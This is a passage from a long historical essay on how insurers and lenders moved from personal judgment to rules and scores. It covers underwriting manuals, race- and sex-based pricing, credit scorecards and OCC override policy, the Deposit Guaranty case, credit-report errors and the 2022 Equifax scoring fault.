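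Some cases did not fit the manual. Webster describes a man of 50 whose right leg, foot and hand had become slightly awkward. Doctors had suggested a brain tumour, Parkinson's disease and a harmless irregularity present since birth. The company should refuse him if he had a tumour, might charge him a very high premium if he had Parkinson's, and should probably charge him the normal price if he had neither. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, the rule did not cover the decisive fact, but here the specialists could not agree on what that fact was.

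By Webster's time, trained staff without medical degrees decided most applications, sometimes including very difficult ones. The medical director helped write the manual and handled the cases that staff referred upwards. Doctors had lost much of their case review work and now supervised the rules.

The new method also reduced one-sided feedback, because a company that insured people with heart murmurs at a higher price could find out how long they lived. Webster thought outright refusal was the easiest and least satisfactory answer. He put the usual upper limit for acceptance at five or six times normal mortality, so companies missed this information only for people above that limit. Insurers also pooled their records, and Brown reports that a joint study published from 1912 to 1914 covered two million insured lives. They changed their practice when results were bad. Before 1931 they rarely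 asked for electrocardiograms or chest X-rays, but they began to require them for large policies after too many of those policyholders died.

Companies could weaken the method without abandoning it. Hannover Re, which was promoting its own credit scheme, complained in 2016 that many new schemes gave credits for good findings but no debits for bad ones. Adding an item to such a scheme can only lower the applicant's estimated risk, whatever the evidence. Other underwriters thought the rules had already gone too far. In *Rules Vs. Judgment*, George (2008) argued that preset variables were adequate only for simple cases, usually younger people and smaller policies. He gave no figures on how often underwriters were right to depart from the rules.

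### Tables that were accurate about race

In 1881 Prudential, an American insurer with many working-class customers, cut the benefits it paid on Black people's policies by a third while charging the same premiums, citing higher death rates. Bouk, in *How Our Days Became Numbered*, describes the legislative battles over discrimination by race. Julius Chappelle, a Black member of the Massachusetts legislature, sponsored a ban that passed in 1884, and Connecticut, Ohio and New York followed by 1891. Insurers could obey these laws and still avoid Black customers, and some told their agents not to look for any.

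Frederick Hoffman, Prudential's statistician, offered a scientific defence in *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896). He collected many mortality figures and concluded that heredity explained them more than living conditions did, and that Black Americans were heading for extinction. Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, answered that poverty and bad living conditions could account for the death rates, and questioned the census figures Hoffman relied on. W. E. B. Du Bois objected that Hoffman had read mixed evidence about a varied population as the decline of a race.

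Comparing forecasts with deaths would not have settled this argument. Suppose a table forecasts 15 deaths a year among 1,000 Black policyholders and 10 among 1,000 white ones, and those numbers die. The table has passed the test that the Northampton table failed. But it would be just as accurate if crowded housing caused the extra deaths, and its accuracy would not settle whether an insurer should charge people more for having been made to live there. Hoffman's forecast of extinction, however, could be checked against later population counts. The Black population of the United States grew from about 7.5 million in 1890 to 9.8 million in 1910.

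Most insurers stopped pricing new policies by race in the 1950s and 1960s, but many kept collecting the old premiums on policies they had already sold. These were mostly small burial policies, for which agents had once collected a few cents a week at the door. State regulators, Florida's among the most active, uncovered the practice around 2000. American General agreed in 2000 to settle for about $206 million, and other insurers settled later. Throughout the overcharging, officials had checked every year that reserves were large enough, but those checks could not reveal premiums that were too high.

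### Whether women should pay for living longer

Finlaison had set separate annuity prices for women in 1829 to stop the Treasury losing money. In the 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power also charged by sex, requiring women to contribute 14.84 percent more than men to its pension plan. Nobody disputed that women lived longer on average, but in *Manhart* (1978) the US Supreme Court ruled that the difference broke the law against sex discrimination in employment. That law protects individuals, and many women who paid the higher contributions would not live long enough to collect more than the average man.

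The Court extended this to benefits in *Norris* (1983). Arizona let its employees choose among annuities from private companies, all of which paid women less for the same contributions. Nathalie Norris, a state employee, could expect $320.11 a month, against $354.06 for a man in the same position. Both rulings concern employers. American insurers may generally still charge men and women different prices for life insurance bought individually.

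The European Union's highest court went further in *Test-Achats* (2011). An EU directive had banned sex-based insurance prices but let governments make an exception where accurate and relevant statistics supported the difference. The Court ruled that exception invalid from December 2012 because, however accurate the statistics were, an exception with no end date contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment.

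Actuaries had serious reasons for objecting to such rulings. The American Academy of Actuaries argued in 1980 that grouping people by expected cost keeps insurers solvent, treats customers fairly and makes insurance more widely available. If an annuity costs the insurer £200 for an average woman and £160 for an average man, and 100 of each buy one, a single price of £180 breaks even. But the men are paying £20 too much, and if half of them leave, the price has to rise to about £187, which gives the rest more reason to leave. This effect seems to have occurred with the old government annuities, where men's share of new nominees rose once women's annuities cost more.

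The danger depends on whether people can leave. Employees in Los Angeles had to join the plan, so men could not drop out if women's pensions were priced too low. Voluntary insurance can also survive the loss of one rating factor. European insurers kept selling life policies after 2012, when they could still price by age, smoking and health. The actuaries' fairness argument is harder to answer with evidence, because it rests on the view that people with equal expected costs should pay equal prices. Someone who thinks nobody should pay more because of their sex or race will not change their mind because the table is correct.

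### Outside data and AI

Insurers can now use machine-learning models to make decisions or set prices using data from outside the application form, such as prescription histories and credit records. A model can reproduce racial differences without being given anyone's race, because where people live, what they buy and how they have borrowed are related to race.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have since issued some version of it. It calls for insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, with named people in charge, and to check models for errors, bias and loss of accuracy over time. Insurers remain responsible for models they buy from others. State examiners may ask for the documents. The bulletin encourages testing but sets no standard test and no limit on how far results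 may differ between groups. Like the British Act of 1870, it lets insurers choose their own methods but requires them to explain those methods. However, the explanation goes to the examiner in confidence, so customers cannot read it.

Examiners also need to know what to ask for. The commissioners' association has drafted an evaluation tool, a set of forms on which an insurer reports where it uses AI, how it governs those systems, which are high-risk and what data they use. A dozen states agreed to try it in 2026.

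Colorado has gone further than the bulletin. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. Life insurers have had to follow detailed governance rules since November 2023, and the state extended these to car and health insurers in 2025. Under a draft testing rule published in September 2023, a life insurer would compare approval rates across racial groups after allowing for factors such as age and policy type. If it approved 90 percent of white applicants and 84 percent of otherwise similar Black applicants, the gap would exceed the draft's limit of five percentage points. Unless chance could explain the gap, the insurer would have to test which of its outside data had caused it.

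Life insurers no longer ask applicants their race, so under the draft they would estimate it from first names, surnames and addresses. The method assigns each person a probability of belonging to each group, and it gets many individuals wrong. If those errors are random, they mix the groups together and make a real difference look smaller. Enough errors could make an actual gap of six points look like four in the insurer's results, and the draft would then require no further testing.

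## Credit scoring and the shrinking room for a loan officer's override, 1956 to 1997

Insurance companies were adding up points for each applicant by 1919, but most American lenders in the 1950s still relied on a credit manager's opinion. Managers at banks and department stores collected information about each borrower and, as the historian Josh Lauer explains in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022), tried to judge whether the person was organised, mature and responsible. They could turn people away for seeming to drink too much, or because of their race, sex or marital status.

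Credit bureaus had kept files on consumers since the late nineteenth century. When they moved these files onto computers in the 1960s and 1970s, memory was scarce, so they kept facts such as the number of credit cards a person had and dropped impressions of character. This left loan officers with less information for judging an applicant's character.

The company that Fair and Isaac founded in 1956 built a separate scorecard for each lender. Poon (2012), in *What Lenders See*, describes how Fair Isaac collected samples from credit offices and hired housewives to process the data. The scorecards gave executives more control over their staff. Fair Isaac's general counsel, Peter McCorkell, gave an example at a Federal Trade Commission forum, recorded in the agency's *The Consumer and Credit Scoring* (1999). In his example, a boss says that losses are too high and everyone must tighten up, but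 each loan officer interprets that differently. With a scorecard, the boss can raise the cutoff by five points and know roughly how many more people the lender will refuse and how many defaults it will avoid.

### A scorecard with three questions

To build a scorecard, Fair Isaac sorted a lender's past borrowers into good ones, whom the lender was glad to have accepted, and bad ones, whom it regretted accepting. McCorkell imagined a population with 16 good borrowers for every bad one, in which people under 30 made up 10 percent of the good borrowers and 40 percent of the bad ones. The odds that an applicant would be a good borrower were therefore 16:1 overall, but 4:1 for an applicant under 30.

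The scorecard below uses his ratios for age and housing, but the figures for past payments are invented. An answer that leaves the odds unchanged is worth 60 points, and each doubling of the odds adds 20.

| Answer | Share of good borrowers | Share of bad borrowers | Effect on the odds | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 10% | 40% | ÷ 4 | 20 |
| 30 to 50 | 50% | 50% | none | 60 |
| Over 50 | 40% | 10% | × 4 | 100 |
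| Rents | 33% | 67% | ÷ 2 | 40 |
| Owns a home | 67% | 33% | × 2 | 80 |
| Has paid late | 14% | 57% | ÷ 4 | 20 |
| Has never paid late | 86% | 43% | × 2 | 80 |

A 27-year-old who rents and has never paid late scores 20 + 40 + 80 = 140. The odds of repayment start at 16 to 1, fall to 4 to 1 because of age and then to 2 to 1 because of renting, and return to 4 to 1 because of the clean record. A lender that loses ten times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one needs odds of at least 10 to 1, or 166 points on this scale, so it would refuse the applicant. Four out of five such applicants would have repaid. At 35, with nothing else changed, the same person would score 180 and get the loan.

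Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the facts are unrelated. Older people are more likely to own their homes, so a real scorecard has to give some facts fewer points than they would get alone. Fair Isaac might start with 50 or 100 facts that predicted repayment and leave most of them out, because the others already carried the same information. If a scorecard left out time in the current job, age and housing would already reflect much of the same stability. A loan officer who thought the scorecard had missed something important, and overrode it for a long-serving employee, could count that stability twice. Insurance doctors risked the same mistake with weight and blood pressure.

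The lender's files also had no repayment records for people it had refused. In another of McCorkell's examples, a lender had accepted 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, with 24 good borrowers for every bad one. Using a procedure it called reject inference, Fair Isaac compared the 3,000 refused applicants with the accepted ones and estimated that the refused group would have had 8.7 good borrowers for every bad one. McCorkell likened this to extending a line on a graph beyond the measured points. The estimate will be too optimistic if the loan officers refused people for good reasons they never wrote down.

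McCorkell was confident that scoring worked better than judgment. In the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), the first part of a Federal Reserve collection of opposing views, he estimated that scoring either reduced late payments or increased acceptances by 20 to 30 percent. He had told the FTC forum that one credit card lender accepted 24 percent of its lower-income applicants, and that 18 percent of those accepted turned out to be bad borrowers. Another lender, he said, could have used scores to accept four times as many lower-income applicants without increasing the share of bad borrowers.

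Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, answered that the comparison used lenders who already wanted to replace their judgmental systems, presumably because those systems worked poorly. The fourfold increase must also depend on estimates for people the lender had refused. Scoring probably beat the average loan officer, as statistical prediction usually does, but these figures are weak evidence of how much better it was.

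### From one lender's scorecard to everyone's score

A scorecard built for a bank did not suit a department store, because their customers were different. In 1989 Fair Isaac released a general score, calculated from credit bureau files, that any lender could buy. Sally Taylor, then one of its product managers, recalls hosting many lunches to explain the score to mortgage brokers. The decisive change came in 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that bought a large share of American mortgages from lenders, adopted the score. That year Freddie Mac also introduced Loan Prospector, a program that assessed a whole mortgage application in minutes.

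These products saved much labour. McCorkell said that a small business loan typically took a loan officer 10 to 12 hours without scoring and 15 to 30 minutes with it. But they were harder for a lender to inspect than a scorecard built for its own use. Fair Isaac kept the formula for the general score private, so a lender could check whether people with higher scores repaid more often but could not see how the scores were calculated. The company also used different scorecards for people with different credit histories, and even McCorkell could not tell a borrower how many points a particular action would add.

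Mortgage lenders also lost some of their freedom to disagree with credit scores. Before scoring, a mortgage underwriter who believed an applicant's account of a disputed debt could disregard the entry. Now the score stayed the same until the credit bureau corrected its file. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to ignore scores based on wrong information, but McCorkell conceded that some underwriters would not make the effort to document such a case for an investor. Bradford added that a lender might have to buy the loan back after an unfavorable audit. Underwriters kept the formal power to make exceptions, but each one now took time and carried a financial risk.

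### What the law asked of scorecards and of people

Congress banned lending discrimination based on sex or marital status in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, and two years later it added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Poon, who describes the debates behind them, calls credit scoring "a handmaiden of oversight and administrative law". Lenders, like the Army engineers with their cost-benefit rules, could point to a procedure when outsiders accused them of acting arbitrarily.

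Regulation B classes a credit scoring system as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions. The lender must derive it by comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, design it to serve a legitimate business interest, develop and validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. The regulation classes any other system as judgmental, including a table of points that was not derived statistically.

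The distinction matters most for age. A statistically sound scorecard may award points for age if it treats applicants of 62 and over at least as well as younger ones. The three-question scorecard meets that condition because it gives everyone over 50 the most points for age. In a judgmental system, an officer may consider age only to interpret some other fact, such as a short employment history.

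Lenders therefore had to test their scorecards to keep this privilege. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's edition of the official commentary on the regulation (CFPB, 2014) suggests one method, calculating the rate of late payment in each range of scores. Under the commentary, lenders should revalidate often enough, using their own data, but it sets no fixed interval. Regulation B required no such test of a loan officer's judgment.

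A refused applicant has a right to specific reasons. If a score caused the refusal, the reasons must be facts that the scorecard used. The lender may choose them by comparing the applicant's points on each fact with the average for people who only just passed, a method the commentary accepts. Suppose those people average 62 points for age, 56 for housing and 62 for past payments. The 27-year-old falls 42 points short on age and 16 on housing, so the lender gives those two reasons. It does not have to explain why either fact matters. A letter may say "length of residence" without saying the residence was too short.

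If an applicant passes the score and an officer then refuses the loan, the letter must give reasons from the officer's own review rather than the score. An officer who refuses on a hunch therefore has to find a reason to put in writing, but no written reasons are owed to an applicant approved below the cutoff.

### How the regulator counted overrides

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out its views on overrides in the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), also known as OCC 97-24. It withdrew this bulletin in 2026. Its examiners had found banks with untrained staff, poor records and too many overrides. The OCC divided overrides into three types:

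- Policy overrides follow a special rule that management has made for certain kinds of application.
- Informational overrides rest on facts outside the scorecard, such as large deposits at the bank.
- Intuitive overrides rest on a "gut feeling".

The broken leg in Meehl's example would justify an informational override. The OCC did not ban intuitive overrides, but it expected banks to record each type of override separately, set a maximum override rate and track how the resulting loans performed.

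It also recommended a standard way of counting, because the companies that sold scorecards used different ones. The high-side override rate is the number of people refused despite scoring above the cutoff, divided by everyone who scored above it. The low-side rate is the number approved despite scoring below the cutoff, divided by everyone who scored below it. Here is an invented bank with 1,000 applicants:

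| | Above the cutoff | Below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 700 | 300 |
| Overrides | 42 refusals | 36 approvals |
| Override rate by the OCC's formula | 6% | 12% |
| Overrides as a share of all 1,000 applicants | 4.2% | 3.6% |

By the OCC's formula, officers were twice as likely to reverse a refusal (a low-side override) as an approval (a high-side override). Dividing by all applicants instead makes low-side overrides look rarer than high-side ones.

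Some banks kept their override counts low by replacing the cutoff score with a band. Anyone scoring from 190 to 210, for example, went to an analyst, and the bank left those cases out of its override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and told banks to use the top of the band as the cutoff. Suppose 200 people score below the band and 100 score inside it, and staff approve 10 of those below and 50 of those inside. The bank reports a low-side override rate of 5 percent, but the OCC's method gives 20 percent. The OCC's method exposed more of the officers' decisions to scrutiny, but a bank that had deliberately left close cases to human judgment would appear to be ignoring its scorecard.

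The OCC accepted high override rates for a while when a bank was moving from judgment to scoring. After that, it advised banks to phase out overrides "not demonstrated to be effective" as soon as possible. That seems sensible for approvals below the cutoff, although the OCC noted that a borrower's quality might take 18 to 24 months to become clear. But because of one-sided feedback, the bank's loan records cannot show that the 42 high-side refusals were right, so this advice would eventually eliminate such refusals even if the officers had excellent judgment.

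### The 10 percent rule that nobody had written

Bankers also came to believe in a limit on overrides that was not in the OCC's bulletin. In December 1999 a reader asked Compliance Action (1999), a newsletter for banks, whether examiners looked for discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10 percent of its scores. The newsletter replied that this was more or less right, at least at the OCC, though the rule was only "word on the street" and was not in the examination procedures. It advised lenders to start an audit at 5 percent or less, and to look for any loan officer "who believes that he or she knows better than the system".

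Nobody had specified the denominator for the 10 percent limit. In the example, the bank's low-side rate of 12 percent is over the limit, but its 78 overrides are 7.8 percent of all applications. A cautious compliance manager would want both figures below 10 percent and, on the newsletter's advice, preferably below 5. A 5 percent limit would allow at most 15 low-side approvals among the 300 people below the cutoff, however many of them had a good case.

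The newsletter also suggested judging the officers by their overrides. If a disproportionate number of the bank's bad loans had scored below the cutoff, this was concrete evidence that the system worked and the loan officer did not. But a good officer can easily fail this test. Suppose the 36 people approved below the cutoff had scores that predicted repayment odds of 4 to 1. About seven of them should default, but only three do. Their actual odds are therefore 11 to 1, just above the 10 to 1 that the lender needs. The bank's other 658 loans have odds of 24 to 1, and about 26 of them default. The overrides make up 5 percent of the loans and 10 percent of the defaults, so the officers fail the test even though the bank made money on the loans they approved.

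The fair comparison is between the number of those 36 people who defaulted and the number the score predicted would default. Even then, a low count could be luck. If each person had a one-in-five chance of defaulting, three or fewer would default about one time in twenty by chance alone. A small bank could need years of records to distinguish a skilled officer from a lucky one, and might already have phased out the overrides by then.

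### Why following the score was safer

Fair-lending law gave banks another reason to discourage overrides. Disparate treatment means treating similar applicants differently because of race, sex or another prohibited ground. According to the commentary that the CFPB republished, scoring systems generally avoid disparate treatment because they treat applicants objectively, but officers could conceivably reintroduce it by adding their own discretion. The OCC reasoned that if a lender relies only on scores, two people with different scores are not in the same position, so giving them different answers is not disparate treatment.

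Overrides removed that protection. Suppose a white applicant and a Black applicant both score 140 on the three-question scorecard. Refusing both is consistent, but if an officer approves only the white applicant, an examiner may ask whether the Black applicant was just as well qualified. The OCC told its examiners to make this kind of comparison, and to check refusals above the cutoff in the same way. At the invented bank, an examiner could compare each of the 36 low-side approvals with the 264 refusals below the cutoff.

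Wayne Rushton, the official who signed the bulletin, told reporters that banks could use overrides to expand a particular kind of lending if they did so fairly. He also warned, in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, that overriding too often might mean treating applicants unequally. A bank could avoid explaining its overrides by making very few.

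Scorecards were still subject to discrimination law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule could be illegal if it hurt one group disproportionately and the lender either had no adequate business reason for it or could have met the same need in a less discriminatory way. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a 2026 rule, amended the provisions on disparate impact. In 1997, however, the OCC gave scorecards a safe harbour that had no equivalent for a loan officer's exceptions. It said it would not look further into the business reason for a scored fact if the fact was statistically linked to repayment and had an understandable connection with creditworthiness.

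Bradford used a deliberately extreme example to show how unequal the results of consistent treatment could be. In it, 10,000 of 100,000 applicants belong to minorities and the rest are white. All the minority applicants and 20,000 of the white applicants score below the cutoff of 620, and one in ten of those in each group would default. The lender follows the score in every case, so it refuses 9,000 minority applicants who would have repaid, or 90 percent of all minority applicants. It also refuses 18,000 white applicants who would have repaid, or 20 percent of all white applicants.

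McCorkell replied to such criticism that income, education and employment were unequal, so an accurate measure of risk could not produce equal refusal rates. He thought the proper test was whether a given score meant the same risk for everyone. Fair Isaac had found that people in postcodes with many Black and Hispanic residents posed about the same risk as people elsewhere with the same score, or a slightly higher one. This finding supports the score's accuracy but does not answer Bradford's question about how many good applicants a lender may refuse to avoid one bad one.

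### Deposit Guaranty

Officers' overrides could carry bias. The clearest case involved Deposit Guaranty National Bank of Jackson, Mississippi, which used a scorecard for about two-thirds of its home improvement loans. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint*, filed in 1999, branch loan officers could override the score and did so often, for inconsistent reasons and with poor records. From 1995 to 1997 the bank refused 493 of 5,513 white applicants, or 8.9 percent, and 830 of 2,597 Black applicants, or 32.0 percent.

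Those figures include loans without scores and do not allow for differences in credit history. The more serious allegation concerned only the scored loans. After allowing for the other neutral factors the bank used, the OCC concluded that Black applicants were at least three times as likely to be refused as similar white applicants. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, this allegedly happened because officers refused Black applicants who scored above the cutoff more often than similar white applicants, and approved Black applicants who scored below it less often.

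Deposit Guaranty denied discriminating and said there were other explanations, and no court tested the evidence at trial. The bank agreed to pay $3 million into a compensation fund, based on an estimated average of $12,000 for each refused application, which implies about 250 people. A larger bank had already bought Deposit Guaranty and removed its branch officers' power to override. The settlement barred the branches from regaining that power during its term, normally three years. A central office now made the decisions, senior staff reviewed every refusal, and the bank capped the percentage of overrides.

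Supporters of scoring saw the case as one of officers misusing a sound rule. A lawyer for the American Bankers Association wrote that the violations came from ignoring the score, not from the scoring model. That is fair, but the bank had also failed to monitor its officers. It had both the scores and the decisions, so it could have compared overrides by race at any time. Removing the officers' power to override stopped the problem but did not show whether any of them had used it well.

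### The applicants whom the score misjudged

The last part of the Federal Reserve's collection, the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), collected five contributors' views on how lenders should handle exceptions. None of them wanted to abolish human review. Stanley Longhofer, an economist, gave the example of an applicant who had missed payments during a documented illness and then recovered. A model cannot easily allow for individual circumstances like these, and he thought minority and lower-income applicants were more likely to have them. Ending human review could therefore hurt some of the people limits on overrides were meant to protect.

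Kevin Stein, of a California coalition that campaigned for lending in poorer areas, recalled that Lawrence Lindsey had run into the same problem while a governor of the Federal Reserve. Lindsey had failed to get a Toys "R" Us credit card, apparently because his file showed too many credit enquiries. The trade press reported that lenders would look harder at this factor. Stein wondered whether lenders had ever reconsidered a factor in this way after refusing a low-income or immigrant applicant. He complained that many second reviews seemed only to confirm the first refusal, and wanted reviewers to consider evidence such as regular rent payments. But he wanted only a few senior people to have the power to override, because each additional person made unequal treatment more likely.

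Chris Aldridge described a more active system at Fifth Third Bank, where a committee met weekly to reconsider every minority applicant refused a mortgage. He reported that the bank refused Black applicants in its home market at a rate 25 percent below the local average, and that its loans performed better than those of similar banks. But Fifth Third also set lending targets for each neighbourhood and trained its staff, so the reviews may not explain these results. No contributor counted how many applicants got loans through overrides, or how many of them repaid.

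Four out of five people with the 27-year-old's score would repay, but a lender that picked among them at random would still lose money. To justify an override, an officer has to know something about the applicant that raises the odds of repayment to at least 10 to 1. A documented illness might do this, but a pleasant interview probably would not.

Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo pointed out that frequent overrides might mean a scorecard had left out something important and needed rebuilding. The OCC had also wanted banks to look for such gaps. If a lender keeps overrides rare mainly to satisfy examiners, it loses some of this information. The people supervising a scorecard would learn more from twenty overrides with the same written reason than from a low override rate.

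Longhofer also thought that "override" was the wrong word for most mortgage decisions. In his account, a model sorts applications into Yes, No and Maybe, and a person decides the Maybes, which reverses nothing because the model has made no decision on them. This is hard to reconcile with the OCC's method of counting, under which approving someone inside a cutoff band is a low-side override. Longhofer's description fits mortgages better than credit cards, where he agreed that lenders often relied on the score alone. His description also makes the override rate a poor measure of discretion, since a lender can give its staff more power by widening the Maybe group.

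Discretion could also move outside the lender. Dan Immergluck, a fair-lending researcher, warned that a lender might leave exceptions to independent mortgage brokers, who were especially active in minority neighbourhoods. The brokers could then favour some customers over others before applications reached the lender, and the lender would record few overrides or none.

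## How errors in credit scores were found, and how the rules for checking them changed, 1970 to 2026

A loan officer can override a wrong score only after noticing that it is wrong, and other people are often better placed to notice. If a credit bureau puts a stranger's debt in an applicant's file, the applicant is most likely to recognise the mistake. If the bureau's software miscalculates, the file looks normal, and the bureau has the best chance of finding the fault. If a scorecard is out of date, the data and the arithmetic may both be right, and the error appears only when someone compares thousands of old scores with the borrowers' later repayment records.

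### Wrong data in the file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let people dispute what a credit bureau held about them. The bureau must investigate free of charge and delete whatever it cannot verify. The original Act required this within a reasonable time, and Congress later set a limit of 30 days, or 45 if the person sends more information in the meantime. Within five business days, the bureau must pass the dispute to the lender or debt collector that supplied the item, known as the furnisher.

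No good figures existed on how many credit files contained errors until Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study the question. In 2012 the FTC had 1,001 people review 2,968 of their credit reports with an assistant. The participants resembled the general public in demographics and credit scores. They disputed any error that might affect their credit, and Fair Isaac recalculated their scores after the bureaus corrected the reports.

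*FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, shows that 262 of the study's 1,001 participants found an error that might affect their score, and 206 got a bureau to change a report. The score changed for 129 of them, and 52 moved into a different risk class, which could mean a cheaper loan. About one participant in 250 saw a score move by more than 100 points.

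The industry responded with a press release on PR Newswire, *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*. If 200 million Americans have credit files, five percent is 10 million people.

The true share could be higher or lower. According to PERC (2017), a research group that had done its own accuracy study, fewer than one in twenty of the people the FTC invited took part, and those who suspected a mistake may have been more likely to join. But participants had no reason to dispute errors in their favour, such as a missing late payment, so the study probably missed most of those. Consumer Reports found a higher rate in 2021. Of its nearly 6,000 volunteers, 34 percent reported at least one mistake, but many of the mistakes were wrong names or addresses, which do not change a score.

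Few people look for errors without help. The industry's press release cites an estimate that 1.3 to 3.9 percent of consumers file a dispute, while 26 percent found a possibly harmful error when an assistant helped them look.

A dispute may also get very little attention. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) describes how Equifax, one of the three national bureaus, handled about 765,000 disputes a month. Equifax reduced each dispute to one or two numeric codes and sent them to the furnisher, the company that had supplied the disputed information, sometimes with a line of text and the person's documents. The furnisher replied with a two-digit code. In the vast majority of cases Equifax accepted the reply without review, even if the documents contradicted it, so the company that might have made the mistake decided whether there was one.

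Even after a person won a dispute, the deleted item could return to the file if the lender sold the debt to a new collector and the collector reported it again. Equifax presumed that a third dispute about the same item within 90 days was frivolous unless the person sent something new. The company agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### A fixed date at Equifax

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. Some scoring models use the current date to calculate values such as the age of a person's oldest account. After the change, they used a fixed date instead. If that date had been five years in the past (an invented figure), a ten-year-old account would have been treated as five years old, and the score would probably have fallen. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into its live system.

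Equifax began investigating on 22 March 2022, partly fixed the fault on 6 April and finished on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the company. Neither the settlement nor the CFPB's order records who first noticed the strange scores. Lenders heard about them roughly six weeks after the repair. The public heard on 27 May, when the trade magazine National Mortgage Professional published *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) after a tip from someone in the credit resale business. Equifax issued a general public statement in August, hours after the Wall Street Journal ran the story, according to CNN's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* (2022).

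Fannie Mae (2022) told its lenders that the fault might have changed about 12 percent of the scores issued in those three weeks. Most changes were small. The trade magazine's source said that fewer than 9 percent of mortgage scores moved by 10 points or less, fewer than 3 percent by 11 to 20, and fewer than 1 percent by more than 20. But Equifax sells many scores, and its own later analysis found that more than 600,000 people got scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax had earlier said publicly that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that moved by 25 points or more, which presumably includes scores that were too high.

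A lender would have struggled to detect this error. Even if every change had been downward, the average score would have fallen by only about one point, based on the mortgage figures. Waiting for defaults to reveal the error would have taken two years. But before the release, Equifax could have run a few thousand stored files through both the old and new code and compared the scores.

Applicants could do nothing, because their files were correct. Equifax argued in court that it had reasonably read the Fair Credit Reporting Act's accuracy requirement as not covering scores. The court let the lawsuit proceed despite this argument, according to the law firm Duane Morris' report *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*.

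Fannie Mae decided in June 2022 that the errors were not "material" under its rules for the loans it buys, according to Orrick's *Fannie and Freddie release updated guidance on credit score coding glitch* (2022). That test makes sense for a company buying thousands of mortgages, but it does not help a borrower who paid a higher rate because of a 25-point error. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders that corrected their customers' rates. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that dozens of lenders and insurers in the New York case made such corrections.

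In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to about 4 million people, or about $25 each before legal fees. The lawyers, quoted in *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026), called the settlement the largest ever under the Act. A judge gave preliminary approval that month and set the final hearing for January 2027, almost five years after the error.

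The state settlements are a better guide to prevention. Pennsylvania's requires Equifax to review and test code that might lower scores before using it. New York's requires the company to check its customers' incident reports at least weekly, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*.

### When the same score comes to mean more risk

In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC was worried about a problem that code review would not have caught. Suppose that when a bank builds its scorecard, there are 60 good accounts for every bad one among people who score 200. A few years later there are 30, so the share of bad accounts at that score has almost doubled, from 1.6 to 3.2 percent. But the scorecard still ranks applicants correctly, because people who score 220 are still safer than people who score 200.

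The OCC noted that the companies that develop scorecards often call a model valid as long as it ranks borrowers in order of risk. A lender may disagree, because its profit also depends on how many good accounts it has for each bad one. If it earns $100 on each good account and loses $4,000 on each bad one, it makes $2,000 on 60 good accounts and one bad one, but loses $1,000 on 30 good accounts and one bad one.

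The bulletin described a worse case, in which the scorecard also separates good borrowers from bad less sharply. In the table, the odds at 200 come from the OCC and the rest are invented.

| Score | Good accounts per bad one at the start | More risk at every score | More risk and weaker ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 220 | 120 | 60 | 42 |
| 240 | 240 | 120 | 60 |

If risk has risen at every score, the bank can raise its cutoff from 200 to 220 to bring the odds of repayment at the cutoff back to 60 to 1. If the score has also become worse at ranking borrowers, the bank has to raise the cutoff to 240 and refuse many more people, most of whom would have repaid.

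Losses can also rise even when the scorecard is as accurate as before. The OCC had seen banks mail offers to everyone in a range of scores and lose far more than they expected, because people with weaker scores were more likely to accept. Suppose half the offers go to people with a 2 percent risk of default and half to people with a 6 percent risk. The bank expects 4 percent of those who accept to default, but if four-fifths of them come from the riskier half, 5.2 percent will.

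A bank could spend two and a half to four years using a scorecard that no longer fitted its customers, because borrowers might need 18 to 24 months to show how well they repaid, and a replacement took another 12 to 24 months to develop and test. The bank could get an earlier warning by comparing new applicants with the people on whom it had built the scorecard, but a change in applicants does not prove a change in repayment. The OCC allowed a bank to do nothing if it was reasonably certain that the shift was temporary, but warned that otherwise it would make more poor loans the longer it waited.

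### The line at 620

The mortgage boom of the early 2000s showed that lenders can change what a score means. By then many lenders sold their loans to investors, who bundled them into bonds. Investors were much more willing to buy certain loans if the borrower had a score of at least 620. A borrower with a score of 621 is nearly the same risk as one with 619, so if lenders treat both alike, default rates should be about equal or slightly lower just above 620.

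In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010) studied subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) whose borrowers had provided little proof of income. The number of these loans roughly doubled at a credit score of 620, and loans just above that score defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often than those just below it. They argued that lenders had little reason to ask borrowers above 620 further questions because they could easily sell those loans, but checked borrowers below 620 because they might have to keep the loans.

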